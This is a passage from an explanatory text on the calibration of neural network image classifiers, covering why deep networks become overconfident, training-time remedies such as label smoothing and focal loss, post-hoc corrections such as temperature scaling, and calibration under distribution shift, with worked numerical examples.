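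Deep networks are often flexible enough to fit every label in the training data, which creates a different problem. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, further training can keep lowering the loss just by enlarging the logits. For example, the X-ray classifier with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 has a confidence of 0.66 and, if its top answer is correct, a loss of 0.42. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.86 and cuts the loss to 0.15, and tripling them gives 0.95 and 0.05, all without changing the answer. The loss reaches zero only if the logits grow without limit.

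Raising confidence can increase the loss on new images, because the network gets some of them wrong. Suppose a two-class network is right on 75% of new images and has the same confidence in every answer. Its average log loss is 0.56 at a confidence of 0.75, 0.79 at 0.95 and 1.16 at 0.99. Its accuracy is 75% in all three cases, so a developer who watches only accuracy will not notice that confidence and loss have risen.

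Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They tracked the network's log loss and error rate on test images. Both dropped after 250 passes through the training data, when training switched to smaller steps. Over the rest of training, the log loss rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest log loss would have given better probabilities but a less accurate classifier. Developers who select networks by accuracy will tend to keep the later, overconfident version.

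### The 2017 experiments on causes

A comparison of two networks trained on CIFAR-100 made the problem well known. LeNet-5, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%. ResNet-110, a 110-layer network of a type introduced in 2015, was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, where LeNet-5 had an ECE of 3.02% and ResNet-110 had one of 4.6%.

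These two networks are both convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns, but they differ in many ways. Guo and colleagues therefore also varied some features one at a time. ECE rose substantially when they added layers while keeping 64 filters in each, and also when they added filters while keeping 14 layers. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

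They also tested batch normalization, a technique that rescales the values passing between layers and makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration at every learning rate they tried. They could not pinpoint the reason.

Weight decay improved calibration. It adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which discourages the large weights that produce large logits. By 2017 developers were using much less of it than before. When Guo and colleagues increased weight decay in a 110-layer network, calibration kept improving well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. This fits the explanation that overconfidence comes from enlarging the logits.

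The authors said they could not claim causality. Changing one feature at a time still gives better evidence than comparing LeNet with ResNet, but the evidence covers only a few networks and the training methods of the time. The results also suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew, but later work did not support this.

### Better-calibrated networks in 2021

Minderer and colleagues tested this prediction on newer image classifiers. They released measurements for 180 models from 16 families, each evaluated on 79 datasets. Two of the best-calibrated families, the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, did not use convolutions. The Vision Transformer divides an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others, while the MLP-Mixer combines information across patches with simpler layers. Both were highly accurate and better calibrated than older networks,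 including those in the 2017 study. This remained true after temperature scaling, which removes general over- or underconfidence.

Within most families, the larger models still had slightly higher ECE, but they made fewer errors. In one pair of Vision Transformers, the larger model had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, against 19.4% and 1.0% for the smaller one. Minderer and colleagues compared the two for a user who can pass doubtful cases to a person at a fixed cost. Despite its higher ECE, the more accurate model had the lower total cost at every combination of costs and referral rates they tried.

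They also looked at pretraining, in which developers train a network on a large general collection of images and then adjust it to the task. They compared versions of BiT, a family of convolutional networks, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data improved accuracy but did not consistently change calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a smaller BiT network was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, and that of a larger one was 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

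The effect of model size reversed under distribution shift. Minderer and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs altered by blur, pixelation and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Calibration generally got worse as corruption increased, but it worsened more slowly for larger models. As a result, the largest models in most families were the best calibrated on badly corrupted images.

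The authors suggested that architecture was a major cause of the differences between families, mainly because neither size nor pretraining explained them. But the families also differed in how their developers had trained them. Tao and colleagues ranked the same architectures by ECE on different datasets in their benchmark of 117,702 networks. The ranking on CIFAR-10 had little relation to the ranking on CIFAR-100, and among the 1,000 most accurate networks, it was negatively related to the ranking on a reduced version of ImageNet. An architecture that is well calibrated on one dataset may therefore be poorly calibrated on another.

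### The calibration generalization gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, propose a simpler way to organise these findings. They compare a network's ECE on its own training examples with its ECE on new ones:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

This inequality is always true, and it splits the problem into two parts. Carrell and colleagues make an empirical claim about each. They report that networks trained with cross-entropy nearly always have a training ECE close to zero, even early in training, when they still make many errors. They also report that the last term, the calibration generalization gap, is no larger than the difference between the error rates on new and training examples. If both claims hold, a network that does about as well on new data as on its training data must be well calibrated.

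This was tested on CIFAR-5m, a set of several million artificial images resembling those in CIFAR-10. A small Vision Transformer learned to distinguish cars from trucks by training on the same 10,000 images for 100 passes. After 608 batches its error rate was still high, but it was well calibrated. By batch 992 it had become overconfident and placed most of its predictions at 0.9 or above. By batch 4,032 its training error and training ECE were close to zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error. One would expect this of an overtrained network, because when every confidence is nearly 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy is nearly equal to the error rate.

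For comparison, they trained a network on fresh images in every pass so that it could not memorise them. Its test ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of error rates. The second claim also held throughout training for both convolutional and non-convolutional networks, which suggests that architecture affects calibration partly by changing how much a network overfits.

This would explain why weight decay helped in 2017 and why extra depth and width hurt. But the bound can be loose. The 110-layer network whose test error fell to 27% had almost no training error, so the bound would allow an ECE of up to about 27%. Guo and colleagues measured 12.67% for a network of that design. Carrell and colleagues also say that neither claim always holds. Their experiments used small artificial images and did not use data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of each image.

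### When a proper loss is enough

Błasiok and colleagues offer a theory of why a network can be calibrated even when its outputs are far from the true class probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives a group of answers a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 70% of them. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 would reduce the average squared loss for this group from 0.25 to 0.21. So if no simple adjustment of the outputs can reduce the loss much, the network can't be badly miscalibrated.

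They make this precise with the post-processing gap, the largest reduction in loss that one can get by adjusting a model's outputs after training. For a yes-or-no event with outcome y, a predicted probability f and an adjustment η(f), the reduction in average squared loss is

2 × average of [(y − f) × η(f)] − average of [η(f)²]

The adjustment may depend on the prediction but may not change by more than the prediction does, which is the same restriction as in the smooth calibration error. That error is the largest possible value of the first average. If it equals s, one can take the weighting that produces it and multiply it by s to get an adjustment. The first term is then 2s² and the second is at most s², so the loss falls by at least s². Hence

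(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap

If no allowed adjustment can reduce the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Conversely, the reduction can never exceed twice the smooth calibration error. Błasiok and colleagues prove similar results for log loss.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach such a point. The authors argue that it plausibly does for deep networks, since a few extra layers could make any of the allowed adjustments, and good training would probably have found any improvement that easy. Logistic regression has no layers to add, so it can remain miscalibrated even at its minimum loss.

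This argument requires the network to be close to optimal on new data, but training only lowers the loss on the training examples. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain how calibration has changed since 2017. In their account, the networks of that time fitted small datasets perfectly, so their training loss no longer tracked their loss on new images. Newer networks learn from such large datasets that the two losses are almost the same.

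BiT networks pretrained on 300 million images were no better calibrated than those pretrained on 1.3 million, which is hard to reconcile with that otherwise attractive explanation. All the networks were then trained further on the same 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and overfitting at that stage may have hidden any benefit from the extra images. Nobody seems to have settled whether it did.

### Underconfidence in recent models

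Some of the more recent image classifiers are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older types, ResNet, Swin Transformer and the Vision Transformer. On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, because their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 9.4%, while the Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6%, which shows that most of its error was a general lack of confidence. The Vision Transformer's ECE after correction was slightly higher, at 2.1%.

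The newer networks also appeared to cope better with distribution shift. On ImageNet-V2, a later test set collected in the same way as the original, their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Hekler and colleagues describe this as improved robustness, but note that shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the initial underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, and warned against calling such models better calibrated. They compared the family to models set for a particular amount of shift, which do badly when there is less of it. Their interpretation seems to fit most of the newer results better too, although the 2025 study also found that the newer networks' confidence changed less than the older networks' did.

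In four biomedical image datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether old or new. Minderer and colleagues had found the reverse on ImageNet. The medical datasets had fewer images, fewer classes and less even class sizes, so a hospital should not choose an architecture by its calibration on everyday photographs.

Pretraining may matter more than the 2021 results suggested. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers adapted from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. The adapted classifiers had clearly lower ECE and Brier scores under shift, and a further test indicated that the improvement in calibration came from pretraining rather than model size. This doesn't directly contradict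 the BiT result, which concerned the amount of pretraining rather than whether there was any.

Image-text models such as CLIP produce probabilities in another way. CLIP's developers trained it to match images with their captions. To classify a photograph, it computes the similarity between the photograph and a short text naming each class, so it needs no labelled examples for the task. These similarities lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for softmax. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.3 with the right class and 0.1 with each of 999 others. Softmax then gives the right class a probability of about 0.001. Dividing all the similarities by 0.02 first raises that probability to 0.96.

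The confidence of such a model therefore depends heavily on the choice of scale. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw similarities of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, give nearly uniform probabilities, so the models are severely underconfident. With a suitable scale, CLIP's calibration can be quite good. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy, and in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) one version of CLIP had an average ECE of 4.97% on four altered or unusually difficult variants of ImageNet.

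The 2026 paper also shows that CLIP can easily lose this calibration when it is adapted to new images during use, without labels. One adaptation method raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 63.2% but also raised ECE to 28.47%. Two others improved accuracy less and had ECEs of 12.09% and 10.93%. For another version of CLIP, several methods concentrated the probabilities more on a few classes. Accuracy improved a little while confidence rose much more, as in the training of the 2017 networks.

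### Label smoothing

Since cross-entropy with ordinary labels drives confidence towards 1, one remedy is to change the labels. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the target probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

target for class k = (1 − ε) × y_k + ε/K

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss on a training example is now lowest when the network gives these probabilities, so enlarging the logits beyond that point raises the loss.

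This method's weakness is that it uses the same ε for every image, regardless of how often the network is wrong. Minderer and colleagues trained copies of one network with different amounts of smoothing and tested them on corrupted ImageNet photographs. Before any correction, some smoothing always gave the lowest ECE, but the best amount depended on how severe the corruption was. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every severity. They concluded that label smoothing merely lowers confidence, and they recommend leaving it out and correcting the probabilities after training. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the underconfident family in their study, was also the only one originally trained with label smoothing. Similar training techniques may explain why the newer networks are underconfident, though Hekler and colleagues did not isolate a cause.

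Label smoothing can also damage discrimination. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that it consistently made networks worse at selective classification, in which a model abstains when its confidence is low, across a range of large tasks and architectures. They attributed this to how smoothing changes the gradient on the largest logit during training.

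With ten classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing lowers the target for the network's top answer by 0.09 if that answer is correct and raises it by 0.01 if it is wrong. It therefore holds down the top logit most strongly where the network tends to be right. This brings the confidence of right and wrong answers closer together and can move some wrong answers above right ones. Temperature scaling can't undo this, because it divides every image's logits by the same number.

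### Focal loss

Focal loss changes the penalty instead of the labels. If p is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ × log p

where γ is a number that the developer chooses. With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, an example whose correct class already has a probability of 0.9 has its loss multiplied by 0.01, while one at 0.5 has its loss multiplied by 0.25. Training therefore gains little from making confident correct answers even more confident.

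Unlike cross-entropy, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If a yes-or-no event has a true probability of 0.9, the expected focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a predicted probability of about 0.69. With unlimited data, focal loss would make a network underconfident. It can still improve calibration in practice, because this bias offsets the overconfidence that comes from overfitting. How well the two cancel depends on γ and on how much the network overfits.

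### Adding calibration to the loss

A more direct approach is to add a measure of miscalibration to the loss. ECE itself is unsuitable because training depends on how small changes in the weights affect the loss, and a small change in confidence either leaves a prediction in the same bin or moves it abruptly to the next one.

Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, replace the bins with comparisons between pairs of predictions. Write r_i for the confidence of prediction i, and c_i for its outcome, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a batch of m predictions, their measure is the square root of

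(1/m²) × the sum over all pairs i, j of (c_i − r_i) × (c_j − r_j) × k(r_i, r_j)

The sum includes each prediction paired with itself. The weight k(r_i, r_j) is exp(−|r_i − r_j| / 0.4), so pairs with similar confidence count most. The measure grows if predictions at similar confidence tend to err in the same direction, because their products are positive, while errors in opposite directions cancel. The training loss is log loss plus this measure times a constant.

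The authors report that this reduces calibration error while keeping more of the network's confident answers. On CIFAR-10, 72% of their network's predictions had an average confidence of 99.7%, while temperature scaling left only 40% at a similar level. This matters if a hospital wants to skip manual review for the clearest cases. However, they note that the method stops preventing overfitting once the network gets every training example right. All the outcomes are then 1, so the measure, like log loss, is lowest when every confidence is 1.

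Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, keep the bins but make their edges gradual. A prediction with confidence c belongs partly to every bin, and its share in bin j is the softmax of

−(c − ξ_j)² / T

where ξ_j is the centre of bin j and T sets how gradual the edges are. A prediction halfway between two centres counts equally towards both bins. With these shares one can calculate each bin's size, accuracy and average confidence, and from them a smooth version of ECE. As T approaches zero, the result approaches the usual ECE.

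Their other objective rewards a network for being certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong:

log(1 + (n_AU + n_IC) / (n_AC + n_IU))

Each n is a gradual count of one kind of prediction: accurate but uncertain (AU), inaccurate but certain (IC), accurate and certain (AC), or inaccurate and uncertain (IU). This objective had the largest effect on ECE in the comparison by Karandikar and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, soft objectives reduced ECE by 82% compared with plain cross-entropy, and by 70% compared with cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling, with a 0.7% relative drop in accuracy. They also describe interleaved training, a procedure for networks that have memorised their training data.

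### Effects on discrimination

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues say that common calibration methods often make it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured this with the AUC, which they define as the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 and on a version of it with very uneven class sizes. Some of their results, in percent, were:

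| Training method | ECE, uneven classes | AUC, uneven classes | ECE, even classes | AUC, even classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.70 | 94.00 | 5.95 | 98.34 |
| Label smoothing | 9.21 | 92.11 | 11.02 | 98.30 |
| Focal loss with a calibration term | 11.32 | 94.16 | 5.71 | 98.34 |
| Pairwise measure of Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues | 25.90 | 94.40 | 8.67 | 98.10 |
| Mixup | 6.10 | 95.82 | 5.49 | 98.54 |

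(Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.)

Label smoothing more than halved the ECE with uneven classes but also lowered the AUC by almost two percentage points. With even classes, it nearly doubled the ECE, probably because it made a mildly overconfident network underconfident. Focal loss with a calibration term and mixup reduced the ECE in both settings without lowering the AUC. The pairwise measure raised the ECE in both, although its authors had reported a significant reduction in calibration error across seven datasets, including CIFAR-100.

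These results come from one type of network and from researchers who were promoting their own method. They are better evidence against label smoothing than for a general conflict between calibration and discrimination. Xia and colleagues had already made the case against label smoothing on larger tasks.

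## Correcting probabilities after training, and what happens when the data change

A developer can correct a network's overconfidence without retraining it. Post-hoc calibration leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds a small function that turns its scores into probabilities that better match its accuracy. The developer fits this function on held-out data because a network often gets nearly all of its training examples right, which makes its high confidence on them look justified.

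The parameters of these functions range from a single number to a matrix with thousands of entries. The more flexible functions can correct more kinds of error but need more labelled cases.

### Platt scaling

John Platt devised this method in 1999 for support vector machines, which are two-class classifiers whose raw score is not a probability. It can also take the logit z of a two-class network:

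corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

The developer chooses a and b to minimise log loss on the held-out data. When b is zero, a value of a below 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. A nonzero b moves all the probabilities towards one class.

The cat-and-dog classifier from the first section always has a confidence of 0.8, but it is right on 90% of its "cat" answers and 70% of its "dog" answers. Its logit for "cat" is therefore 1.39 when it answers "cat" and −1.39 when it answers "dog". With a = 1.10 and b = 0.67, Platt scaling turns these into probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30 for "cat", which match the observed frequencies.

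As long as a is positive, cases with higher scores still get higher probabilities, so the correction does not affect how well the score separates the two classes. It can still change some answers, because b can move a probability across 0.5. Platt also softened the labels slightly to avoid overfitting. With 98 positive held-out cases, for example, the target for each is 99/100 instead of 1.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

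Histogram binning sorts the held-out cases into bins by predicted probability, as for a reliability diagram, and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there. If 210 of the 300 held-out X-rays with a predicted probability of pneumonia between 0.8 and 0.9 show pneumonia, every later X-ray in that range gets 0.70. Unlike Platt scaling, the method does not assume that the right correction has the shape of a sigmoid, but it loses some discrimination, since an X-ray at 0.81 and one at 0.89 now get the same probability.

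Isotonic regression sets the bin boundaries from the data and never lets the corrected probability fall as the original one rises. Suppose four equally large groups of cases have predicted probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and observed frequencies of 10%, 50%, 40% and 70%. The middle two frequencies are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges those groups and gives both a corrected probability of 45%.

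With more than two classes, developers usually apply either method to each class separately and then rescale the results to sum to one. This can change the classifier's answer. Suppose the X-ray classifier gives "healthy" 0.66, "pneumonia" 0.24 and "other disease" 0.10, and the separate corrections turn these into 0.40, 0.45 and 0.10. After rescaling they are 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11, so the answer has changed from healthy to pneumonia. Guo and colleagues found that such changes tended to lower accuracy.

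### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax. For an image with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| T = 1 (no change) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| T = 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The first class has the highest probability at every temperature, so the method never changes the classifier's answers or accuracy. As T grows, all three probabilities approach one third.

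The developer again picks the value with the lowest log loss on the held-out data. The slope of the loss is zero at this temperature, which means that the average logit of the correct class equals the average it would have if the predicted probabilities were true. Suppose the network gave every image the logits 4, 2 and 1 in some order, and the class with the highest logit was correct for 63% of images, the next for 23% and the last for 14%. The correct class would have an average logit of 0.63 × 4 + 0.23 × 2 + 0.14 × 1 = 3.12. The probabilities at T = 2 imply the same average, while those at T = 1 imply 3.65, so the best temperature is 2.

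A single temperature cannot correct errors that differ between classes. The cat-and-dog classifier is already right on 80% of its answers, so the best temperature is 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two images has the higher confidence. At T = 1, an image with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.91, and one with logits of 2.2, 0 and −20 has a confidence of 0.90. At T = 2, their confidences are 0.69 and 0.75.

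### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues compared these methods on 19 combinations of network and dataset. They also tried two extensions of Platt scaling to many classes. Matrix scaling multiplies the list of logits by a full matrix and adds a separate constant for each class, so every class's new logit can depend on all the old ones. Vector scaling allows each class only its own multiplier and constant. Some of the results, as ECE in percent, were:

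| Network and data | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 13.24 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge |
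| Text network, Reuters news | 0.85 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

Temperature scaling removed more than 90% of the measured calibration error for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, and about two thirds for ResNet-152 on ImageNet. It did not help on Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated. The error there rose from 0.85% to 0.91%, a change too small to mean much with about 2,200 documents.

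Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE for 10 of the 15 image networks, but histogram binning or vector scaling sometimes did a little better. The claim in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" that temperature scaling outperformed all the other methods on images is therefore slightly too strong. Many of the differences between methods are small enough to depend on the choice of bins, though the large ones, such as matrix scaling's failure on CIFAR-100, do not.

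### Why one number was enough

Vector scaling can give each class its own multiplier, but in these experiments it learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, which made it almost equivalent to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was "intrinsically low dimensional". This fits the previous section's account of training. If networks become overconfident because training keeps enlarging all the logits, dividing them all by one number should undo most of the overconfidence.

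Matrix scaling can do everything that temperature scaling can, so its poor results must come from the fitting. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it has 10,100 adjustable numbers to fit using 5,000 held-out images. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it has just over a million to fit using 25,000 images. On CIFAR-10, where it has only 110, it did almost as well as temperature scaling. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that matrix scaling amounts to adding another fully connected layer to the network, which can overfit the held-out data just as the network overfitted the training data.

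### Where one number falls short

Temperature scaling can fail when classes overlap, so that some inputs could belong to either of two classes. Suppose a network is right half the time on images in the overlap and always right on the rest, and each group makes up half the data. If the network has memorised its training labels, it may give both groups a confidence of 0.99. A higher temperature can lower both to 0.75. This matches the overall accuracy, so a check of the top answers would find nothing wrong, but the correct figures are 0.5 for the overlapping images and 1.0 for the rest.

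*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves that temperature scaling performs worse as the overlap between classes grows, for networks that fit their training data perfectly and whose outputs do not change too abruptly near the training examples. Training on blended images with a modified form of mixup stays robust as the overlap grows. The performance of temperature scaling also declined rapidly in an experiment with two overlapping clouds of artificial points. So temperature scaling works best where the network's confidence already separates easy cases from hard ones and is just too high throughout.

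According to *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020), distribution-free calibration is impossible for scores that vary continuously. A hospital using such scores therefore cannot get a guarantee that its corrected probabilities are accurate to within a stated margin, whatever its patients are like. Hardly any two cases share a score, so correcting each score separately requires assuming that nearby scores behave alike. Platt and temperature scaling depend on this assumption.

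Histogram binning, which divides the cases into a fixed set of groups, can come with a guarantee that temperature scaling lacks. If a bin contains 400 held-out cases, its observed frequency is within 0.07 of the true one in at least 95% of samples, for any population. Temperature scaling nevertheless often had the lower ECE in 2017. The guarantee covers the average over each bin, so a hospital that wants narrow bins has to collect more cases.

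### Richer corrections that do not overfit

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, argue that the usual corrections are too simple even for easy problems. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the logits in each follow a bell curve, with mean m_1 and standard deviation s_1 for positive cases and m_0 and s_0 for negative ones. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of a positive case with logit z are

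½ × (1/s_0² − 1/s_1²) × z² + (m_1/s_1² − m_0/s_0²) × z + a constant

If the two standard deviations are equal, the squared term disappears and Platt scaling has exactly the right form. Otherwise no choice of a and b gives the right probabilities. Berta and colleagues show that with more classes, matrix scaling is likewise enough only if all the classes have the same spread.

With many classes, the full squared form would have far too many adjustable numbers, so they did not try it. Instead they made matrix scaling safer with a method called structured matrix scaling. It applies temperature scaling first, then allows changes to each class's multiplier, its constant, and the effect of one class's logit on another's. Each kind of change has its own penalty, which weakens as the number of held-out cases grows, so with little data the result stays close to plain temperature scaling.

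They tested it on 1,365 combinations of model and task from 65 tabular datasets, with models that included boosted trees and two neural networks. They compared log loss and Brier score before and after correction. A correction applied to the outputs cannot add information about the input, so any improvement in these scores must come from calibration. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.0148 on average and structured matrix scaling by 0.0210, while ordinary matrix scaling raised it by 0.0642. Isotonic regression also did badly on log loss, because it can give a class a probability of zero, and the penalty is infinite if that class is correct. Structured matrix scaling was the only method that beat every other by a statistically significant margin.

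For deep image networks, temperature scaling alone achieved nearly all of the improvement. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, it reduced the log loss by 0.602, and the new method reduced it by 0.608. For the older LeNet-5, the reductions were 0.134 with temperature scaling and 0.273 with the new method. Guo and colleagues predicted that corrections with so many adjustable numbers would overfit even with penalties, which now looks wrong. Their observation that adjusting one number removes most of a deep image network's calibration error has held up.

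Berta and colleagues also found that the original code for temperature scaling sometimes missed the best temperature. On their datasets, it worsened the average log loss by 0.0278. Its developers have since fixed it, but earlier comparisons that used it may have understated how well temperature scaling works.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Suppose a hospital has 999 held-out scans. For each, it takes one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, sorts these numbers and finds the 900th smallest. If that is 0.85, the hospital reports every class with a probability of at least 0.15 for a new scan. The scan with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 would get the set "healthy or pneumonia". The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are not calibrated,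 though a poor classifier produces larger sets. But the 90% is an average over all patients. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) compare it to quoting the average survival rate for a cancer instead of a rate for the patient in question. They note that a guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about the data. Conformal prediction also requires new patients to resemble the held-out ones.

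### When use does not resemble the held-out data

Guo and colleagues state that they assume the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. Few classifiers in use meet this condition for long. The data change when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner or another hospital with different patients adopts the software.

The simplest change is in how common each class is, which Kompa and colleagues call label shift. Suppose a classifier is calibrated at a hospital where 30% of the X-rays show pneumonia, and a clinic where only 5% do starts to use it. If X-rays with pneumonia look the same in both places, and so do those without it, Bayes' rule gives the effect exactly:

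new odds = old odds × (odds of pneumonia at the clinic / odds of pneumonia at the hospital)

A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. The ratio in brackets is 0.053/0.429, or about 0.12, so the new odds are 0.49 and the right probability at the clinic is 0.33. Without correction, about two thirds of the patients for whom the classifier reports an 80% chance of pneumonia will not have it. Subtracting 2.1 from every logit for pneumonia fixes this, and requires only the rate of pneumonia at the clinic. Temperature scaling could not do this, because it cannot favour one class over the other.

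Calibration can also fail under covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of disease given a particular image does not. Suppose half of the answers at a confidence of 0.8 come from fixed scanners, where 90% are right, and half from portable ones, where 70% are right. At a clinic with only portable scanners, the accuracy at 0.8 is 70%. If the developer knows how the mix differs, she can refit the correction with more weight on the held-out cases from portable scanners. Kompa and colleagues cite work that extends the guarantee of conformal prediction to covariate shift. Neither method helps with a type of scanner that is missing from the held-out data.

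### Corrupted images and ensembles

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of how well calibration methods work when the data shift. For images, they used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. As the distortion increased, every method became less accurate and less well calibrated. Temperature scaling had a low ECE on clean and slightly distorted images. Its ECE rose significantly with stronger distortion, but it still did better than no correction.

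Deep ensembles held up best. A developer makes one by training several copies of a network on the same data from different random starting weights and averaging their probabilities. Suppose five copies classify X-rays as "pneumonia" or "healthy", each with a confidence of 0.95. On a clear X-ray, all five answer "pneumonia", so the average probability of pneumonia is also 0.95. On a blurred one, three answer "pneumonia" and two answer "healthy", so the average drops to 0.59. The ensemble is less confident when its members disagree, which happens more often on unfamiliar images. A fixed temperature cannot make this adjustment because it is the same for every image.

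Ovadia and colleagues used ensembles of ten networks. Larger ensembles, up to 50, helped a little more, but five networks gave most of the benefit. They also tested whether ensembles do better merely because they have more weights. Under medium and strong distortion, single networks with twice as many filters were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the smaller ones, so size alone does not seem to explain the result. The drawback is that the developer must train and run five networks instead of one.

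Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and averages over many runs, also tended to beat temperature scaling when the data changed. A Bayesian method that learns a range of values for each weight had the lowest accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits but gave the best probabilities on heavily rotated or displaced ones. According to Kompa and colleagues, the comparison also showed that such methods were hard to use and worked well only on simple datasets.

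### Inputs far from the training data

Some inputs do not belong to any of the classes the network was trained to recognize. Ovadia and colleagues tested digit classifiers on images of letters, and most of the methods still produced highly confident predictions.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this high confidence is unavoidable for a common type of network. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the logits change at constant rates. Unless two classes have exactly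 the same linear function there, one logit exceeds all the others by a margin that grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 1.

For example, if the gap between the top two logits grows by 0.1 for each unit of distance, a two-class network has a confidence of 0.73 at a distance of 10, 0.993 at 50 and 0.99995 at 100. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the gap, so an input has to be twice as far away to get the same confidence. No fixed temperature stops confidence from approaching 1 as the distance grows, and a rule that rejects low-confidence answers will miss these because their confidence is high.

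The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues say their result does not directly apply to images, though they could still construct meaningless images that received high confidence. The theorem is probably more relevant to measurements such as laboratory values, where entering a figure in the wrong unit can make it a thousand times too large.

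Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, an older type whose outputs depend on the distance to stored examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes for inputs far from the training data. For ReLU networks, they propose adding noise images during training, searching near each one for the variant that makes the network most confident, and training the network to give all classes equal probability on that variant. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs without harming accuracy on the original task.

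### Shifts between hospitals and scanners

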